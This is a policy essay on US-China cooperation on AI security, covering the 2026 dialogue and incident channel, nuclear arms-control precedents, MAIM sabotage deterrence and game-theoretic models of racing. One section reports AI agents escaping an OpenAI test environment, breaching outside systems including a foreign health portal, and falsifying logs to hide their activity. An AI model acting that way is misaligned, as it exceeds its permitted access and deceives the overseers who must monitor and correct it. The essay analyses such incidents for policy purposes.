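# Cooperating with rival states and non-state actors on AI security: the case for it and its risks

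## The parties, the forms of cooperation and the agreements so far

Cooperation on AI security means governments, companies, scientists and others acting, together or in parallel, to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm. Such harm includes accidents with powerful models, cyberattacks that these models make easier, and weapons that fire without a human order. Cooperation among allied governments draws few objections, but people disagree about cooperating with rival governments and with groups outside any government.

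Supporters of cooperation argue that dangerous AI in one country can hurt people in every other country, so no state can protect itself alone. Opponents reply that cooperation gives technology, secrets or time to a rival that may break its word. Much of the recent evidence comes from the United States and China, whose leaders met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time.

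### The parties and the terms

A state's rival is another state whose gains in military or technological power it sees as a threat. Rivals can be at peace and trade heavily with each other. The United States and China are rivals over AI in this sense. President Donald Trump told reporters on 20 November 2026, "Whoever wins SI wins" (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). "SI" is short for "super intelligence", his administration's preferred name for AI.

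A non-state actor is any party that is not a government, such as a company, scientific body, armed group, criminal network or hacker collective. In May 2026 the Los Angeles Times reported that a model from one such actor, the American company Anthropic, had revived interest in US-China talks by causing alarm in Washington and Beijing. People in industry and government regarded the model, Mythos, as an unprecedented cyberweapon. Both governments also worry that non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists will misuse AI, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

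Cooperation includes both coordination and collaboration. Parties coordinate when they pursue a shared aim separately, as when two governments each instruct their own armed forces to keep a human in charge of nuclear launches. They collaborate when they do the work jointly. For example, engineers from both countries might test a model in the same laboratory.

Arms control is agreement to limit weapons or their use. One example was New START, which capped deployed US and Russian strategic nuclear arms until it expired in February 2026. An AI counterpart would be a treaty banning weapons that choose and attack targets without a human order. The United States and China have no such treaty.

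A confidence-building measure lowers the risk that one side misreads the other, without limiting weapons. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose one for AI, a standing forum in which U.S. and Chinese officials would discuss AI risks and incidents. They draw on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. They interpret the precedents as showing that the two countries can sustain such a forum when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see some practical or strategic value in attending.

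Unofficial dialogue, which diplomats call track II, consists of talks between experts who do not speak for their governments. In October 2025 American and Chinese participants in a dialogue on the digital economy agreed a text, which the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025) published. They recognised that AI poses "systemic risks that no single country can address alone", but this did not bind either government. In track 1.5 dialogue, officials sit alongside the experts. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) describes a session in Beijing on 25 August 2026, where Chinese government agencies and think tanks met American participants, including the Asia Society. The agenda included AI.

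### Forms of cooperation, from the least to the most revealing

The forms of cooperation differ in how much each side must reveal about its models, weapons and weaknesses, and therefore in how much a rival can learn.

Governments disclose less to each other through parallel statements than through any other form of cooperation. Each announces the same rule for its own conduct and reveals only its intentions. In November 2024, for example, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping each affirmed that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

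An incident channel is an agreed line through which rival governments can warn each other of serious AI accidents or attacks. A government that sends such a warning admits that something has gone wrong, and may reveal where its defences are weak.

Shared standards require an exchange of methods. If two governments want a common test of whether a model can plan an attack on a power grid, each must show the other how it tests, which can reveal what it is able to detect and what it fears. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends this kind of exchange as an early step, with each side sharing its approaches and tools for a short list of narrow risks that engineers can treat as technical problems. Red lines and restrictions on releasing models might come later, once the two sides have gradually restored a minimum of trust.

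In joint testing, engineers from both countries work on the same model. The visiting engineers learn how the model behaves and where it fails, even if its owner withholds the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and would let a rival run a copy.

Inspection reveals more than the other forms of cooperation. One side lets the other's people or instruments into its data centres or military sites to check whether it is keeping an agreement. Checking compliance is called verification, and some agreements would be hard to verify from a distance. For example, a drone looks the same from outside whether or not a human approves each shot.

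The order is rough, since an urgent warning during an attack can reveal more than a routine exchange of test methods, but it fits the US-China record fairly well. By the end of November 2026 the two governments had made parallel statements and agreed to set up a line for warnings, and a US cabinet member had spoken of exchanging test methods. Neither government's published account of their September agreement provides for joint testing or inspection.

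### From Woodside to Beijing, 2023 to May 2026

The first high-level US-China talks on the dangers of AI took place in Woodside, California, in 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi Jinping and his foreign minister appeared serious about wanting an emergency line for AI between the two capitals, and the meeting led to official talks in Switzerland the next year.

Those talks, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, were the first formal AI dialogue between the two governments. Both sides published accounts, but Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* finds no major substantive agreement in the public information. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to US export controls.

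Two American officials of that period explain the Chinese attitude differently. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security advisor, thinks Chinese officials saw loss of control as a rather abstract danger because Chinese companies were applying AI in particular industries while American ones raced towards general intelligence. He adds that they tend to regard any American proposal for limits "as being a trap". Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in Geneva, doubts that the indifference was real. He says that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely and that leaders of China's top laboratories have complained openly that they lack computing power, so on his account China did not choose to fall behind. The Los Angeles Times reports that Beijing won greater concessions in earlier negotiations by claiming to be behind the United States.

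Neither man's comments to the newspaper settle the disagreement, which affects how to interpret later Chinese statements. If Sullivan is right, more capable models should make Chinese officials take the danger more seriously, and their recent language about human control may reflect a change of mind. If Remler is right, the officials knew of the danger all along, and there must be another reason for that language, such as a wish to slow down the leading country.

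In November 2024, at their meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that the decision to use nuclear weapons must remain in human hands. This is narrower than the deal the Los Angeles Times describes, which would keep AI out of nuclear command and control altogether. A rule covering only the decision would still allow AI to sort radar data or advise an officer, as long as a human gives the order. Sullivan nonetheless valued the agreement as proof that the two governments "could actually do something on AI". He says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found little interest.

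By September 2026, there had been no official AI dialogue since the Geneva talks more than two years earlier. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls this gap remarkable given how fast the technology is developing and the growing number of incidents (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

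Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 reopened the subject. Shortly before the trip, a senior US official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel of communication on AI but had not yet decided what form it should take. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that almost no US policymakers favoured formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a winner-take-all race. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed their governments would hold a dialogue on AI.

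### The dialogue and the incident channel, September 2026

Xi paid a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had held preparatory talks with Chinese officials the weekend before, where he focused on an incident channel. The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

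Each government published its own account of the result. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September, Washington time. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints its wording. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), dated 26 September. The State Council, China's cabinet, published the same passage on AI, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes it.

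| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
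| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | The leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | No such item |

On substance, the two texts match almost word for word, which suggests that officials negotiated the passage together. The only real discrepancy is the name: the White House listed the new term as something both leaders had agreed on, while the Chinese ministry left it out of its eight items and wrote "AI" throughout. The term itself matters little, but two months later the United States again claimed an agreement without a matching Chinese statement, this time on a more important subject.

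The Chinese document also reports that the armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", but does not connect the memorandum with AI.

Much about the channel remained unsettled. Neither text defines an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what kinds of notification each side would give the other. American officials also stressed the limits of the deal. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said during the September meeting that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

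### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent set out American hopes for the dialogue in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in control. He said the coming leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue.

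Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, includes three statements from him that do not all describe the same rule. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The first version would require a human to take part in every decision, down to a single drone strike, while the other two would allow machines to act alone in anything short of a major operation.

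VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. In the Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This fits Bessent's account but does little to confirm it. The sentence presents Xi's own view and does not mention military decisions, and Financial Express' *US-China talks* shows that he had used similar language at the White House on 24 September.

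The three-way declaration that Trump, Xi and Russia's President Vladimir Putin issued the same day also does not mention AI. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) contains the whole text, four short points on United Nations reform, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear weapons. The last point commits the three countries to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, found that all three governments had published similar versions, which differed mainly in the order of the names. So the leaders could put a shared position in writing that day when they wanted to. But a US-China understanding on AI would not necessarily belong in a document that Russia also joined, so its absence there is weaker evidence that none was reached than its absence from China's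 own account of the Trump-Xi meeting.

On 20 November, Trump also told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, a change of direction for a president who had long opposed regulating it. He did not say what the guardrails would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

The evidence best supports describing the Shenzhen result as an oral understanding on military AI, reported by one side. If it holds, it goes well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. Its practical meaning depends on details that neither government has supplied. One is whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each attack, a question raised in a Czech news report, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Another is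 how anyone would monitor compliance, as noted in TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Such gaps matter because China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than an adversary, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA. Unless governments define which decisions belong to humans, he said, commanders under wartime pressure may simply accept an AI's recommendations. A human would then be involved, as Bessent's formula requires, without exercising much judgment.

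The United States and China continued to compete. Bessent said in the same interview that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories must keep their lead. In the week of the summit, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor quoted in Global Times, reads the American position as an attempt to manage risks jointly while keeping the technological advantage, and Bessent's remarks support that reading.

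It is unclear whether the dialogue held the exchange that both September texts had promised for November. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview mentions a session. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit of major economies in Miami, which The Standard's *Pyongyang's Beijing pivot* (2026) dates to 14 and 15 December. Reuters expected the unfinished business for that meeting to be tariff cuts and the tariff truce, and did not include AI.

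## The argument that security requires the rival's participation

When Bessent spoke to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in November 2026, he presented the AI dialogue as a form of self-protection. It would shield both countries from the technology's risks and prevent misunderstandings between them, according to a Russian state outlet's report of the speech, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The reasoning is older than AI, and it has four premises:

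1. Serious AI harms cross borders, whoever causes them.
2. No state can prevent those harms by its own defences, its technological lead or its threats.
3. The rival shares enough of the interest in preventing them to keep a bargain.
4. Engaging with the rival changes what it does.

The argument depends on four premises: the harms cross borders, a state cannot stop them alone, the rival has an interest in a bargain, and engagement makes a difference. If either of the first two were false, a state would not need its rival. If the rival had no interest in a bargain, the bargain would collapse, and if engagement changed nothing, talks would waste time even between well-meaning governments.

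### Origins in nuclear strategy

Thomas Schelling, an economist, and Morton Halperin, a political scientist, made the argument about nuclear weapons in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They defined arms control as any military cooperation between potential enemies that served one of three aims: making war less likely, reducing the cost of preparing for it, or limiting its scope and violence if it came. Two sides can pursue these aims without liking each other, or even owning fewer weapons.

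In *The Future of Arms Control*, from the same year, Schelling described war and preparation for war as non-zero-sum, meaning that one side's loss is not always the other's gain. In the standard example, surprise attack, two states each have a reason to fire first because each fears that the other will destroy its own missiles on the ground. If both make their missiles harder to destroy, that reason disappears, and each state is safer partly because its enemy feels safer. Schelling saw such measures as an extension of ordinary military strategy, though he admitted that the relation with potential enemies was "still only dimly understood".

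Richard Danzig, Secretary of the Navy under Bill Clinton, applied similar reasoning to AI accidents in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Deterrence, he wrote, "is a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents". The threat of retaliation can discourage an attack, but nobody chooses to have an accident. Danzig expected the American military to lose control of some of what it built, and other states to acquire similar technology soon afterwards and spend less on safety. He concluded that the United States must help its opponents control their own systems, and proposed agreed reporting systems, shared controls, common contingency plans, norms and treaties. The incident channel of September 2026 closely resembles the reporting systems he proposed.

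Danzig's version is more demanding for a government than Schelling and Halperin's. Two nuclear powers can each benefit from a bargain without caring how competent the other is. But if the danger is an accident, a state has a direct interest in its rival getting better at handling a powerful technology, and that interest is much harder to defend at home than a bargain.

### Harms that cross borders

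In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. (Agents are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps without waiting for instructions.) OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing several models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. The models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI says these actions conflicted with the goals of the tasks it had set, and that an unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

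Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and that the agents also reached other outside parties' systems. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, VOA reports.

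The Australian case is the better evidence for the premise because the portal belonged to a foreign government. Hugging Face is an American company, so the attack on it shows only that agents can escape the firm that runs them. Neither case is known to have caused grave harm. Together they show that an AI system can break into outside computers without anyone having ordered it to, and that it can do so across national borders. The claim that such an accident could become a catastrophe is still a prediction, but after the breach of a health data portal it is easy to imagine the example that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave VOA, an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

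Both intrusions began at a company in the leading country, so the premise gives Beijing as much reason to want American participation as Washington has to want Chinese participation. As the Los Angeles Times points out, Chinese negotiators could argue that American companies' strategy is pushing the world towards danger.

Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, drew a similar conclusion about companies. AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret", he said in a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). He had a commercial reason to say this, since his business depends on openness, but the agents' recent breach of Hugging Face was a good example of his point.

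The premise is about harms that spread by themselves. Danzig's examples were pathogens, computer viruses, radiation and AI systems. The premise doesn't cover the many AI failures that stay inside one country, such as a drone that crashes on its own army's training range or a model that gives poor advice in one country's tax offices.

### Defences and a technological lead

Bessent, by contrast, said on 20 November that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that are being used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne. This argument has some merit, because a defender with the better model can find and repair weaknesses before an attacker finds them, as OpenAI also argued after the July breach.

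A lead does not protect a country from its own accidents, however, and may cause more of them. Danzig thought that pursuing superiority would raise the risk of losing control, because it means building complex, unfamiliar systems before anyone understands them. He also thought that other countries almost always obtain a new technology soon after its invention. If so, a lead mainly gives a country more time. Trump said in September 2026 that the American lead over China was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

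Danzig was also sceptical of the central safeguard in the Shenzhen understanding. He wrote in 2018 that keeping humans "in the loop" of new military technologies appeared on inspection to be of "little and declining benefit".

Resilience is a stronger alternative to cooperation. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to survive the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. They would make the AI industry and the systems around it harder to disrupt, and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. The plan does not depend on winning or slowing the AI race, and a government could start on it without China's agreement. Another analysis from RAND, the American research institution that published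 the plan, argues that resilience becomes more valuable as AI risks grow more severe and spread more easily. In bad scenarios, a country's ability to recover could decide whether it survives.

Resilience limits the damage from a harm that has already begun. That is probably enough for a breached data portal, because the government can fix the vulnerability and restore the system. It would be a poor response to an engineered pathogen or an AI system that nobody could shut down. The premise that no state can protect itself alone is therefore persuasive for the worst AI incidents but too strong for many others.

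### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A state could also try to stop its rival by force. The best-known proposal of this kind is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) developed in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

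They begin with superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it alone might invent weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even make itself safe from nuclear retaliation. To prevent this, its rivals would watch its projects and disable any bid for dominance they saw, by cyberattack if possible and by missile strike if necessary. Because every state can foresee this, none makes the bid. Above all, the three want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and build their successors.

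In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain why such threats would be credible. The most advanced models need hardware worth billions of dollars, housed in data centres that are too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. They also distinguish MAIM from nuclear deterrence, which threatens punishment after an attack. MAIM would disable a project before it succeeded, so it could work even if the victim never learned who was responsible.

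A government has to detect a dangerous project before it can sabotage it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments could see enough. Chips and data centres are fairly visible but are a poor guide to progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with R1, a model that needed much less infrastructure than American ones, partly because of better algorithms. Research is also spread over many laboratories, and a breakthrough could come too fast for spies to report it. Spying would also cause trouble, since an agent who can measure a rival's progress can usually steal its methods too.

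In one scenario Arnold describes, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, Washington mistakes this for a rush to build superintelligence, and American forces attack a harmless project. In the opposite case, American spies miss a new kind of model and Washington acts too late. Since each government knows the other might attack by mistake, each has a reason to attack first.

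Better intelligence would not remove every problem. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that a state might carry on with its programme even under a credible threat of sabotage. It would lose the programme whether it gave it up or a rival destroyed it, but carrying on leaves some chance that the sabotage will fail.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat should apply to especially risky methods, above all recursion. A state that avoided those methods could keep the rest of its programme, so it would lose much less by complying than by being attacked. I see no flaw in this logic, but it requires each government to know which methods the other is using, and Arnold thinks they cannot know this.

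The two sides also disagree about how quickly recursion could produce superintelligence. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks it could happen within days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence might slow AI down, but not that it could stop it permanently. It adds that improved defences could make matters worse, because if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, and any crisis would be far more dangerous.

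MAIM needs a good deal of cooperation. Hendrycks and Khoja say that its minimal forms require no new treaties, but that more stable forms include verification and enforcement. They want governments to discuss red lines with each other and eventually to allow AI-assisted inspections of data centres. They expect wary rivals to accept limits only when someone can detect and stop violations, so they think threats come first and agreements follow. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would instead rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience from the start, an approach that also involves the rival.

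Threats also do little to prevent accidents like the one in July. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that deterring recursion would prevent one way of losing control of AI. But the July accident happened during an OpenAI security test, and foreign threats against a bid for dominance would not have kept OpenAI's agents off the internet.

### Whether the rival shares the interest

Chinese officials have given mixed signals about whether they fear losing control of AI. At the Geneva talks in 2024, the Chinese delegation reportedly dismissed the worry as academic. China's public account of the talks was more positive. 24 Chasa's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*, a Bulgarian report based on Radio China, describes a constructive exchange on AI's risks and a Chinese offer to help develop global standards. It also records Beijing's objection to American restrictions on China's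 AI sector.

By the autumn of 2026, Xi was raising the subject himself. He said at the White House that China and the United States had "the capability and responsibility" to manage AI for good and keep it under human control, as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports. He made a similar appeal in Shenzhen.

Speeches are easy to make, and a country that is behind benefits from anything that slows the leader. Trump interprets Chinese caution this way. "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot", he told reporters in September, according to CBS News. Sullivan described a similar suspicion among Chinese officials, who in his experience regard American proposals for limits as a trap. Each government therefore suspects that the other's talk of safety is a tactic, but the danger could be real even if both are right.

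Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese see "multiple races" and concentrate on spreading AI through their economy. If he is right, Beijing could accept limits on superintelligence without giving up much, because it was not racing to build it. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says that people in the American AI world find this hard to believe and wonder whether China is hiding an AGI programme. But the newspaper reports that most insiders take Beijing's stated priorities at face value.

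Actions that are difficult or embarrassing for a government would be better evidence of its intentions than further statements. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an incident channel would first require each government to make its major AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. A government that imposed this duty on its own companies and then passed on an embarrassing report would show that it wanted the channel to work.

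### Restraint as a two-player game

A simple game shows how much shared interest a bargain needs. Two states each choose to restrain their most dangerous AI work or to race. The table gives State A's payoffs, and State B has the same choices and payoffs.

| State A's choice | State B restrains | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that B restrains. A's expected payoff is 4p if it restrains and 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, if it races. Restraint is therefore the better choice when 4p > p + 2, which means p must be above 2/3. For example, restraint is worth 2.8 and racing 2.7 when p is 70%, but restraint falls to 2.4 and racing to 2.6 when p is 60%.

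Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a rabbit. Mutual restraint is stable because neither state gains by breaking it, but mutual racing is also stable because stopping alone cuts a state's payoff from 2 to 0. Each state may therefore race only out of fear that the other will, so anything that makes the other side's restraint more believable can change the outcome.

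If the payoff for racing against a restrained rival rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2. Restraint would be better only if p were above 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a state certain of its rival's restraint would race, since 5 is more than 4. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, although mutual restraint would have given them 4 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance cannot solve it, so something has to change the payoffs.

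The threat of sabotage is one possible way to make restraint the better choice again. If a state expected its rival to wreck any project that got too far ahead, racing might be worth less than 4. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* disputes this. It argues that this kind of deterrence, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), does not settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour, and that the uncertainty makes miscalculation more likely.

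The risk of losing control of AI also changes the payoffs. Suppose that winning is worth 5, but any race has some chance of ending in a disaster that leaves both states with 0. If that chance is above 20%, racing against a restrained rival is worth less than the 4 that each state gets from mutual restraint. At 40%, restraint is the better choice if the rival is more than about 55% likely to restrain itself too. At 5%, racing is always better. People who agree about everything else can therefore recommend opposite policies if they disagree about the chance of disaster.

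Hendrycks and Khoja also disagree with their critics about how much a state could gain from leading in AI. They think AI systems that improve themselves could turn a short lead into an overwhelming one. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, is among the critics who question whether one state could gain a decisive advantage, given that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so neither the advantage it would give nor the risk of disaster can be measured.

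Narrow bargains on AI look like the stag hunt. A government gives up little by warning its rival about a runaway agent and gains little by keeping quiet. A limit on the most capable models looks more like the prisoner's dilemma, at least to American leaders. Trump has said that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes". He may be wrong about the payoffs, but governments act on what they believe the payoffs are.

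### Whether engagement changes what the rival does

Experts have changed such beliefs before. Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), a study of nuclear arms control, credits an American community of experts with a key role in creating the ideas and practices that governments came to share. Leaders had no nuclear war to learn from, so the experts' theories and models shaped what they expected one to be like. Leaders today are in a similar position regarding loss of control of advanced AI.

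The evidence from AI diplomacy is weaker. Chinese leaders' language about human control became more prominent after two years without an official AI dialogue, so official talks can explain little of the change, although unofficial meetings continued. Events may have mattered more, above all the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model. Sullivan had failed to interest the incoming Trump team in the subject, but shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 he told the Los Angeles Times that its attitude had changed "in the past few weeks". Alarm over Mythos seems to have done more than his advice to persuade Washington.

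Even so, the two governments have not reached the same position, despite the alarm. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most the relationship can support. VOA reports that he still expects dialogue to help both governments understand the risks.

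So far, engagement has produced a dialogue and a plan for a warning line. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects would be a harder test of the premise, because it could lead a Chinese or American laboratory to change how it tests a model or to delay the model's release. No public evidence yet shows that talks between the two governments have done either.

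## The objection that cooperation gives away strategic advantage

The American officials who negotiate with China on AI also say that the United States must stay ahead of it. Critics of the talks doubt that it can do both. They fear that whatever makes AI safer in both countries will also help the weaker one catch up. Three claims often run together in this objection:

- A technological lead protects the country that holds it.
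- A lead makes AI development safer, because the leader can afford to take its time.
- Cooperation shrinks the lead.

Each claim can be true without the others. For instance, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations is one of the strongest advocates of keeping the lead, but according to VOA, he told a panel that dialogue with China could serve as a confidence-building measure.

### A lead as protection

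People who want to preserve the American lead usually compare AI with earlier military technology. Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told a House committee in April 2026 that supplying China with the best AI chips would be like selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race (Bloomberg Law, *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China*, 2026). Two months later, Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, stressed in Senate testimony that export controls are important to America's technological, economic and security advantages.

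Chips dominate this debate because the United States and its allies control much of the supply. FDD Action's *Secure Line Readout* (2026), the advocacy group's summary of a congressional briefing, states that "Compute is power". In *Protecting the Foundation*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, McGuire calls controls on advanced chips and chipmaking machines one of Washington's most powerful tools. Members of Congress want to go further with the MATCH Act, a bill before the House in the spring of 2026 that targets chipmaking machines already in China. FDD Action thinks the bill could make the machines of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, obsolete within a few years.

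Chinese scientists agree that they are short of computing power. In January, the Washington think tank FDD (2026) published testimony quoting several who spoke at a Tsinghua University meeting. Lin Junyang of Alibaba gave at most a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI said the gap might even be widening. They may have had reasons to sound gloomy, such as winning state support, but Daniel Remler, the former State Department official, told the Los Angeles Times something similar: Anthropic's Mythos model had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair".

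Estimates nonetheless put China months behind the United States. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress in April 2026 that China's best models lagged American ones by "several months or more". Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that estimates of the gap between the best closed models and the best open ones, which anyone can download, ranged from about four to eight months. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, but this gap is only a rough guide to China's position. Trump's own estimate of a year to a year and a half is at the high end.

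These numbers are compatible with a large and growing American advantage in chips. A laboratory with fewer chips can still copy a method once someone else has shown that it works, or copy a model's behaviour. In April 2026 a White House memo, described by the Los Angeles Times, accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. The memo did not say that Beijing had approved the practice. Smuggling also narrows the gap. FDD Action cites an American indictment over more than $2.5 billion worth of diverted Nvidia servers.

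A lead of several months therefore protects against some dangers, such as cyberattacks. It protects much less against a nuclear-armed state that will have similar AI within the year, unless the leader can use those months to gain a permanent advantage. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that controls aim to slow China and buy time, but argues that controls alone will not stop it from developing advanced AI. How the leader uses that time then matters as much as how long it lasts.

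### A lead as time for caution

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave the best-known recent answer in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He argued that withholding chips from autocracies would give democracies a buffer, which they could use to build powerful AI more carefully and still finish first. This argument for a lead rests on safety, so even someone who doesn't care about national power could accept it.

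Using a lead to allow time for caution conflicts with the argument from protection, because the delay shrinks the lead. Suppose a country is eight months ahead and delays its most powerful model for six months of testing. If its rival keeps working at the same pace, the lead falls to two months. A government that values the lead for its own sake will be reluctant to accept that loss. Trump and Bessent, who both want to keep the American lead, have reason to avoid using it up this way.

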